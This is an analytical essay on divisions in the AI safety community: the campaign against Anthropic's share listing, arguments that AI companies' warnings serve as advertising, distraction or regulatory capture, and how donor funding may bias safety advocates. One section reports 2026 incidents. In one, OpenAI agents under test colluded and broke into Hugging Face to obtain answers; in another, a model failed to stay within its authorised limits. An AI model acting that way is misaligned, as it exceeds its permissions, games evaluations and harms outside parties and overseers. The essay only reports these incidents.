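The interviewer concluded that the field is more divided than an outsider might infer. Seven of the 17 experts expected human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some improvements, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the usual story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or the gradual collapse of human institutions. Four thought AI would probably improve very rapidly once it could do AI research, and one thought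 this unlikely. These are minimum counts, because not everyone discussed every topic.

The interviewer looked for a range of opinions, which made disagreement more likely. But no one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the influential group that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, was available, so the sample lacked some of the field's most pessimistic members. The experts were also told to give their own views and not defer to others. Their answers therefore show that members can disagree when asked to think independently, but not how often they do so unprompted. The mistakes they named most often included "not enough independent thought" and "being too insular."

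The interviews are good evidence against the idea that the community has a single doctrine about how AI will develop. But everyone in the sample accepted, at least to some extent, that AI poses an existential risk, so the interviews provide little evidence about how the community treats people who think the whole danger is exaggerated.

### The break with Anthropic

Some of the 17 experts thought the community had made a mistake by supporting the leading AI companies and so intensifying the race between them. That complaint became open opposition in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety published the "MisAnthropic Statement" on the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its central claim is that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

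The short statement says that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself, even though the company warns that people might lose control of such AI or use it to gain too much power. It accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and calls on readers to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". At least 80 people signed, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the statement doesn't say who wrote it or ask investors for anything specific.

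Other advocates also rejected the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on letting AI build more powerful AI by itself, and Coxon spoke to them.

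If the community is open to evidence, some of these critics should have changed their minds about Anthropic because of things it did, whereas a mere rival faction would have opposed it all along. Several had opposed it all along, including two who needed no new evidence to reject it. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, had already written that there are "no 'good guys' building superintelligence" (Elmore, in *Anthropic delenda est*). Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who signed the statement, thinks superintelligence would leave no survivors whichever company built it first.

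Others did change their view of Anthropic. Coxon worked there until September. Nolan reports that the safety community was among Anthropic's closest allies for most of the company's history, and that some prominent people broke with it only in the months before the listing. They had specific reasons to point to. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* cites the company's promise to pause, which it dropped in February, and a passage in its prospectus that describes using each Claude to help build the next as a "virtuous cycle" and a possible competitive advantage.

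The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic resisted several bills, including California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Exame points out that Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it did not formally endorse it. A year later Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies to disclose their safety practices. The Center replies that the company supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans.

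Before the statement appeared, Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, had published a list of reasons to distrust Anthropic, and Dario Amodei answered him at length. Amodei listed decisions that he said had lost the company money or influence, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz praised him for replying and agreed that the decisions had hurt the company, but thought circumstances had forced several of them. Both men discussed whether Calvin's criticism was true, whereas in an echo chamber it would have been a reason to distrust him.

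According to Exame, Hendrycks told Gizmodo that some organisations privately agreed with the statement but wouldn't sign because they feared damaging relationships or losing funding. If so, outsiders see less dissent than there is. But this is also a convenient explanation for why more groups didn't sign, and some people had other reasons. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert told Gizmodo that the text was too strong.

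A hostile opinion piece in Dossier describes the affair as a fight between two groups of "doomers", one that wants Anthropic to control AI and one that wants to shut the industry down. It says both want to take power away from ordinary people. The disagreement about who, if anyone, should build advanced AI is real. But the signatories also include Guillaume Verdon, the accelerationist who posts as Beff Jezos, and the entrepreneur George Hotz, who both want AI to advance faster. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, so commercial rivalry may have played a part.

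The split therefore reflects both old factions and new evidence. It shows that many safety advocates will attack a powerful former ally over its conduct, even alongside people they usually oppose. It shows much less about whether they would accept evidence that AI is safe, because their complaint assumes that AI is unsafe, as Anthropic's leaders also do. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed fears of an AI apocalypse, could sign without sharing that assumption, since a company can act against its own warnings whether or not they are true.

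## The case that warnings of danger serve the companies that give them

Anyone who shares Pinker's view that an AI apocalypse is fanciful has to explain why companies that sell AI keep warning of one. Many critics say the warnings are good for business, but they cite several different benefits, often without distinguishing between them. Karl Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, writes that executives want to make their software look more capable than it is and to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the executives get to write. Others add that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing.

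Critics claim that warnings advertise the product, distract from present harms, and win rules that shut out rivals. The last two claims fit together less well than critics suppose, because a company that wants to distract lawmakers hopes they will leave it alone, while one that wants a protective licensing scheme needs them to act. Evidence against one claim also may not count against the others.

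### Warnings as advertising

An AI powerful enough to kill everyone could presumably also do routine office work. If customers and investors reason that way, warnings about its danger also advertise its abilities. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". She says that Sam Altman spoke of existential risk in 2023 and that he and other executives have since moved on to warning that AI will destroy jobs. Kinzinger thinks such predictions give investors the message that they must not miss the boom.

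Critics of technology can do this advertising for free. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's boasts as warnings. For instance, someone who warns that a social network can control its users' minds repeats what the company would like advertisers to believe. The Vice podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies Vinsel's idea to AI. But Vinsel was writing about outside critics, who help the company by accident, so his idea explains how a warning can be useful to a company, not why the company's own leaders give one.

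If AI companies warn of danger in order to advertise, their warnings should cluster around times when they need money. The record is mixed. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI that improves itself, in June 2026, and Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, both in the months before the company sold shares to the public. But Amodei's most hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, came out in October 2024, a month before Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion. The largest AI companies raise money so often that almost any statement falls close to a funding round. To settle the question, somebody would have to collect all the warnings and check whether they cluster around funding rounds more than they would by chance.

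The stock-market listing may even have made warnings less welcome. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) claimed in June that AI companies' bankers wanted them to tone down fearful language before selling shares. A trade site is weak evidence for a claim about private advice, but bankers would have little reason to want the warnings toned down if they worked as advertising. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus don't support either side, because securities law requires a company to disclose its risks.

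Companies that don't warn are a harder problem for the theory. Every AI company wants customers and investors, so if warnings attract them, every company should warn. Yet Yann LeCun mocked such fears for years as Meta's chief AI scientist, while Meta was spending billions on AI. A defender could answer that warnings suit only some companies. Anthropic charges businesses for access to models that it keeps on its own computers, and it can present itself as the careful supplier. Meta gave its main models away for anyone to run, and a frightened government might have banned that. This answer is plausible, but it changes the claim, because Anthropic would then be advertising its carefulness more than its product's power.

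Companies that wanted to spread alarm would presumably let their staff join in. The research group Palisade recently released interviews about existential risk with current and former employees of AI companies. According to Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, most of those who speak are former employees, because the companies discourage current ones from discussing the subject, mainly through social pressure. He thinks this refutes the theory that the warnings are marketing. It counts against a campaign to cause as much fear as possible, but a company that used alarm more carefully would also want to choose who spoke and when.

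The best example for the advertising theory is a product that its maker calls too dangerous to sell. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the capabilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview had increased so much that it would not make the model generally available. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the announcement and treats talk of danger as a long-established tactic for fending off regulators. In 2019 OpenAI similarly held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months and received worldwide press coverage. However, a company that holds a model back loses revenue from customers who would have paid for it. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei included the delay of Mythos among the costly decisions he listed in his reply to Nathan Calvin.

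Warnings can hurt AI companies in other ways. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei's warnings had contributed to a backlash against data centres, which the industry needs to build in large numbers. Amodei replied that his messages had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits" (The Indian Express, 2026). He blamed the backlash on a general distrust of companies and governments, and said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

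The advertising theory is most convincing for predictions about work. An employer who hears that AI will soon do half the jobs in his office learns that it could cut his payroll. He learns much less about whether to buy AI from a warning that it may kill him.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes an argument against the warnings that doesn't depend on their timing. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but that it can do nothing about this while less cautious manufacturers exist. If AI companies believe their own warnings, he argues, they must stop work immediately and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders, which he calls "doom trolling". But an employee may sincerely believe the warnings and keep working because she expects a less careful company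 to take over if hers stopped. Even if she is wrong about that, she isn't trolling. The analogy is also inexact, because Ford could end the danger from its trucks by closing its factories, while the danger from OpenAI's models would remain if Anthropic closed its laboratory.

### Warnings as a distraction

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI with tobacco to argue that warnings of existential risk serve as a distraction. Nicolas Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making. He describes how the heads of several American cigarette companies decided, at a meeting in New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953, to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Other industries copied them, and even nuclear companies, whose reactors can fail catastrophically, always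 played down the danger. AI executives, by contrast, talk about how their products might one day wipe out civilisation.

Kayser-Bril dates the strategy to 2023. Until then, he writes, officials who discussed the risks of AI meant documented problems such as discrimination, and the European Union was negotiating the AI Act to address them. In March, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed observed it. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was repeating it in a speech that also praised voluntary rules designed by the companies. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He doubts that the executives planned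 this at a secret meeting and thinks they more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

The history supports him less than he suggests. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, keeping its duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and adding duties for the makers of general-purpose models. The Commission did not formally propose to delay and loosen the Act until November 2025, when European politicians were worrying about competitiveness. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also hadn't signed the March letter. But TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to keep its general-purpose systems out of the Act's high-risk category, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. A company that warns about distant dangers and lobbies against rules on nearer ones fits the distraction claim, whatever its leaders believe.

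People can also worry that warnings of existential risk are a distraction without accusing anyone of using them as a strategy. In 2023 the editors of Nature wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a view that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel makes a related complaint that academics too often study the latest hyped technology instead of the ones that are already hurting people.

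Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present problems. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant saw five headlines with opening lines, either all about catastrophic risks, all about present harms or all about benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

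Headlines about AI causing a catastrophe made people rate it as more capable of doing so, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose instead of falling, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. Participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe.

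One result from May pointed the other way. People who had read about catastrophe thought that present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction, this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). In June, with a larger sample, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero. If reading about catastrophe does distract people in this way, the effect is probably small.

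Reading five headlines differs greatly from living through years of news coverage, though, and the distraction claim is mainly about institutions. Committees have limited time for hearings, so they can't divide their attention between two problems as easily as voters can. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

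In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) look at what governments did. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophes. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues accept that addressing current problems and preventing catastrophes sometimes compete, since removing bias from training data might do little to prevent an AI takeover. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but readers can check the bills and the order themselves. It is harder to know what governments would have done if nobody had talked about extinction.

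Extinction may also be a poor subject for holding the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concrete harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern than extinction does. But Mowshowitz reports that after Coxon's resignation in September 2026, the pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to American voters had grown as much in a week as in the whole previous year. Even then, AI ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues Shor tracks.

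### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how people with opposite motives can support the same rule. His example was the bans on Sunday alcohol sales in some parts of the United States. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Baptists gave politicians a moral reason they could state in public, and bootleggers could quietly reward them for acting on it. The two groups did not have to meet or agree about drinking.

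Yandle's model is most useful for explaining the details of a law. The Sunday bans stopped shops from selling alcohol but let people keep drinking it, which is what a bootlegger would have wanted. The model is no help in judging whether the Baptists were right, because the bootleggers' support for the ban had no effect on how harmful alcohol was.

The history of meat inspection fits this pattern. Dirty meat was a real danger, and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) disgusted readers with its account of Chicago's slaughterhouses. Within months, Congress passed a law on federal inspection. But Malone (2026), in *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, points out that the largest meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell to Europe. They mainly fought to make taxpayers pay for the inspectors, and they won. Smaller packers then had to meet the same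 standards with less money. Malone is a partisan writer, but the historian Gabriel Kolko told much the same story in 1963.

In AI, one person can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Amodei, for example, may sincerely fear what he is building and also gain from the rules he proposes. David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in October 2025 and made the charge more specific in August 2026. By then, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were supporting what Sacks called a "FINRA for AI", after the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves. Sacks said the self-policing was a "fig leaf" for a new government agency that would test and approve models before release. He called the agency a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that it would slow the industry badly and become "pure regulatory capture", as Freedom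 Bunker reports.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how rules might keep out competitors. An audit costs roughly the same whoever pays for it. Anthropic could have paid for a $5 million audit with a few hours' revenue in 2026, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank would have spent half its money. Legal liability, by contrast, costs a company more when its product does more harm. Townhall observes that Amodei asks for audits in his September essay but does not mention product liability. There is precedent for the suspicion that rules could keep out competitors, since the Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new major carrier in the 40 years it regulated American airlines.

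Amodei answered the general charge in August, in his exchange with Baker. He said that people in Silicon Valley treat regulation, regulatory capture and concentrated power as the same thing, and that many people elsewhere see regulation as something that "constrains corporate power". Sacks replied that rules often exist because rich industry groups persuaded governments to write them. Both descriptions are true of some laws. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also has a stake in which one people believe, because investors in start-ups gain if the rules stay light.

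### What the companies did about California's bills

Two California bills provide a test of whether large AI companies use fear to win protection from smaller competitors. If they do, the companies would support safety laws, and those laws would burden start-ups more than large companies.

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, did not fit this prediction. The Nation (2024) reported that it covered only models larger and more expensive than the most powerful existing ones, so most start-ups would have had nothing to do to comply. Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, by a critic of the bill, lists some of the bill's effects as liability for developers of large models, an industry of safety auditors with a regulator to oversee it, and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, while Musk's company xAI supported it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side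 of the Story* counts Anthropic as a supporter after the legislature accepted some of its changes, but this overstates the company's approval, which was qualified.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and supported SB 1047, concludes that three of the biggest companies proved the capture theory "exactly wrong" by opposing the bill. Their opposition does show that they were not behind it. But a company that wanted protection would still oppose a law that made it easier to sue. It would prefer a licence, and Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, a year before OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI's record therefore fits a narrower theory, in which large companies favour official approval and resist liability. It also fits the simpler theory that OpenAI supported regulation more readily in general than when a specific law was proposed.

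In 2025 SB 53, a law that requires disclosure and protects whistleblowers, reversed part of this pattern. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly before it passed, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI said only afterwards that it could "live with it". Jack Clark said that Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard but Congress had moved too slowly, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone. A law that exempts small companies from its heaviest duties is poorly suited to crushing them. Sacks could reply that legislators can lower the threshold later, and that rules which differ between states are hardest on companies with few lawyers. The law added little burden for Anthropic, however, because the company already published much of what it required.

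A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress is better evidence, because it shows what the company asked for when it could write the rules itself. The draft, which leaked in 2026, would have overridden much state law, according to Mowshowitz, who was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Calvin complained that it also set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a company's model. Sacks and Calvin both accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that suit it, but Sacks expects it to want a strict gatekeeper and Calvin thinks it wants a weak one. On this point, the draft looks more like what Calvin describes. A single weak national rule would help Anthropic, but it would help start-ups too.

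### Fears that came before the companies

In October 2026 Alexander answered all these theories in a post on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the leaders now warning of danger gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that the supposed plots would be foolish if real.

Alexander supports his first point with a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, and with individual cases, chiefly Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for ten years and, as Alexander himself mentions, had to leave in 2023 to speak freely. Hinton is therefore an example of someone who gave up a position to warn people. Bengio, who stayed at a university, fits the argument better. When Alexander remarks that LeCun, who is not worried, runs a $3 billion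 AI company, he uses a little of the same reasoning he objects to when critics apply it to Anthropic.

His evidence about the leaders' past is stronger. In October 2013, when Amodei was a biologist and did not yet work in the technology industry, he took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the risk of superintelligence. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared a race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped that they would cooperate. That year he hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win, which suggests that Brockman did not see cooperation on safety as a way to beat competitors.

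Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and that governments should regulate it. He didn't help found OpenAI until ten months later, but he was already running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and by May he was using the danger to recruit Musk as a backer. In an email that later came out in court, he argued to Musk that if nobody could stop AI, it would be better for someone other than Google to build it first.

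When Musk said in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", he did not yet have an AI company of his own. But he had invested in two, Vicarious and DeepMind, the latter before Google bought it in early 2014. Alexander overlooks these investments when he says the remark came before Musk had any business ventures in AI. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology, not to make money.

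These early statements are good evidence that Amodei, Altman and Musk did not invent the danger to sell products, but much weaker evidence about why they talk about it now. A belief can begin honestly and later become useful, and people have less reason to re-examine a belief that is useful to them. Altman's 2015 email shows how quickly this can happen. An early fear also does not explain why someone prefers one remedy to another. Among the rules that might make AI safer, a sincere executive may still find the ones that suit his company the most sensible.

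### The calls to slow down in 2026

As well as giving warnings, the companies delayed some of their own work in 2026. In July OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit weaknesses in software. Its AI agents found a way to communicate with each other and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of some of the answers, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI (September 2026) said it had paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it shelved the next version of its main model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. By the end of November Anthropic had delayed the start of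 training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei that Hot Air quotes.

The companies also asked for help to slow down together. In July, the statement "Pacing the Frontier" had asked only for the option of taking more time. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) explains that Amodei's essay of 12 September requested an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

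Critics call this a cartel: competitors agreeing to restrain themselves at their customers' expense. If OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed their next models, each could spend less on research and keep selling its current ones without fear of falling behind. Sacks replied to Amodei and Altman on 13 September in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told them to "go ahead" and slow down, because their two companies were the frontier and did not need anyone's permission. He wrote that slowing down unconditionally would earn them goodwill, but that if they held out for their preferred rules, everyone would know they were seeking regulatory capture. He added that slowing down was good business anyway, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack could bring huge lawsuits.

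Sacks deserves credit for saying in advance what would change his mind, and the companies have partly met his condition by delaying some work before any law required it. But if caution is good business, as he says, the delays are weak evidence of their motives. They still count against the idea that the warnings are only advertising, because an advertiser has no need to hold back its product. His test is also flawed because two sincere companies might each refuse to delay work first and instead ask for an agreement or a law that bound them both.

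The request for a waiver is similarly ambiguous. Competitors who agree on how fast to develop their products may be breaking the law, so companies with an honest plan would also know to ask the government first. Townhall treats the request as the strongest evidence for a cartel, because Amodei evidently knew about this legal risk.

Kinzinger is suspicious partly because such fierce rivals agreed so quickly. Some evidence suggests that at least one company saw the public alarm over Coxon's resignation as an opportunity. The day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published an essay calling for mandatory national safety rules. Malone reports that Lehane described the "policy window" as open and wrote, "We intend to use it." Safety campaigners would also use such a moment, so his words are clearer evidence of good timing than of bad faith. Goble (2026), in *AI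 Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety*, argues that timing alone is not evidence of coordination, and that a real danger can coexist with a commercial advantage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) suggests another reason why executives may become alarmed at the same time. They work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and see early results from future ones months ahead. But outsiders can't check warnings based on this private knowledge.

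A cartel of the two leaders would fail if other companies caught up while the two held back. Townhall estimates that the best openly available models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind. The leaders would gain from a slowdown only if it also restrained their competitors, which depends on which companies the law restricts. A limit on only the most advanced models would give start-ups time to catch up. If every company approaching the frontier needed approval, the leaders would keep their advantage.

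Amodei's essay calls for regulation of "all US frontier AI companies", including those that won't cooperate voluntarily. His second essay, in November, is more detailed. According to Hot Air, he wants companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, and government agencies or organisations they license to test it. The government could block a model's training as well as its sale. These powers are much closer than SB 53 to the gatekeeper Sacks predicted, and if misused they could protect Anthropic from competitors. But they could also block Anthropic's own models, which a bootlegger would be unlikely to request. Townhall considers Meta the competitor with the most to lose from such rules, yet the chief scientist of Meta's AI division signed "Pacing the Frontier".

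Much would depend on who did the testing. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside AI companies, and he named METR as a suitable group. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", though METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A start-up that needed such a firm's approval would have good reason to ask how much of the firm's income came from Anthropic.

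## The case that funding and careers shape what safety advocates believe

METR, the group that Amodei would like to see working inside AI companies, says it takes no money from them. It relies on donors, including Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $548,000 for METR among the grants Tallinn planned that year. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round. Critics of the safety community argue that advocates who live on money from people who fear AI have a reason to keep finding it dangerous, and also to go easy on any AI company their donors partly own.

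Suppose a researcher at a safety charity concludes that AI will probably turn out fine. That conclusion removes the reason for her job. Her donors will look for a more urgent problem, journalists will stop calling, and her expertise will lose much of its value. The prospect of these losses can bias her judgement without anyone threatening her, by leading her to check reassuring evidence a little harder than alarming evidence.

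Jobs at malaria charities also depend on the problem the charities fight, but anyone can look up how many people malaria kills. There is no such count for extinction, so a donor has to judge a safety group's work partly by whether its conclusions seem reasonable. Alarming conclusions will seem more reasonable to donors who are already alarmed.

### Ng on the rewards for alarm

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, listed several incentives to warn of AI doom in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch. Some apply to companies that want investors or rules against competitors, and others apply to individuals. He says talk of extinction is an easy way to get attention and lets a researcher or a legislator play the saviour. Someone who persuades lawmakers to regulate AI can also sell companies help with the new rules, and Ng points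 to such a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of California's SB 1047.

Ng also describes how a person's views might become more extreme. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receives praise, and then makes a stronger one. After a few such statements, the person feels obliged to stay consistent with them. Psychologists call this commitment and consistency bias.

Ng says he has seen people change this way, but he gives no names or numbers. An optimist whose followers cheer when he mocks "doomers" could go through the same steps. Ng doesn't mention grants. He also has his own stake in the debate, since he runs a fund that builds AI start-ups. He warns that an individual's motives are hard to guess, and says he usually prefers to argue about a policy's effects.

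### Where the money comes from

Tallinn was a sceptic until March 2009, when he talked with Eliezer Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He later invested in DeepMind and more than 100 other start-ups, hoping to "displace money that doesn't care". In 2021 he led a $124 million investment in Anthropic, although he worried that another AI company would speed up the race. By 2023 he thought his plan had failed.

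Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He has said he can give only so much because shares in private companies are hard to sell. Anthropic's listing should make its shares easier to sell.

Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025 twelve evaluators estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn decided how far to trust each evaluator, software combined their estimates, and he made some final adjustments. This process allocated $34.33 million to more than 80 recipients, though he may not complete every grant. The total included $1.6 million for MIRI, $1.3 million for Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, and $919,000 for FAR.AI. Evaluators on a "Fairness Track" accounted for $1.8 million, about 5 per cent of the total and less than the fund had expected.

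Some evaluators lead groups that also applied. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who run MIRI, were both evaluators, but nearly all of MIRI's money came from a different panel, which included the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Scientists in many fields also judge each other's grant applications, but here the practice means that members of the community help decide which of its critics can afford to work full-time.

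Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are much larger donors. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that they have supplied most of the $7 billion distributed by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. One grant to Redwood Research, in November 2025, was worth $36.6 million, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That is more than Tallinn's fund recommended for all its recipients that year. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that safety infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

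Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, states that he has moved shares worth $500 million into a non-profit, but this is unconfirmed. If he has, he can't profit from those shares, though a higher share price would still give the non-profit more to spend. Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX invested $500 million, more than either man. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy managers sold the shares to help repay customers, Fortune (2025) reports.

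### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research.

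At the end of the announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted its aims, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", but did not name those advisers. Their advice may well have been good, since Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to become extraordinarily important if powerful AI arrived soon. But outsiders could not tell how much friendship had influenced the judgement. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI also complicates the theory that safety funders support only people who warn about AI, because OpenAI was trying to build advanced AI.

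Five months later, Open Philanthropy largely stopped publishing such disclosures and removed most of the old ones. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives privacy as a reason, and says that Open Philanthropy would miss some of its best opportunities if it ruled out grants to people its staff know. That argument is plausible in a small field. Staff still had to tell their managers about relevant relatives, partners, close friends and former employers. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei, who is now Anthropic's president, and he joined the company in 2025.

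### Which way the donors push

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it was often reluctant to provide too much of any one organisation's funding. It was comfortable with OpenAI, which had other sources of money, but said this was less true of its other grantees working on AI risk. A group with one dominant donor has good reason to care what that donor thinks.

The most useful belief for an applicant seeking funding is that the danger from AI is serious and that her work could reduce it. An applicant who thinks catastrophe is certain has little to offer even a donor who fears AI, because by her own view no project could prevent it.

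Shares in Anthropic add a different pressure. A long pause in AI development would probably cut the company's value, and with it the budgets of donors who hold its shares. Future donors may matter more than present ones. The founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price, 16 times what Coefficient has given away in its history. Employees have money to give too. Soon after a funding round in February 2026, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*

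The director of a safety charity can see where the next large gifts are likely to come from. She might soften a report on Anthropic, or criticise OpenAI more sharply for the same conduct, without anyone asking her to. The Next Web points out that if AI shares crash, money for checking on AI companies will shrink, perhaps just when the checking matters most.

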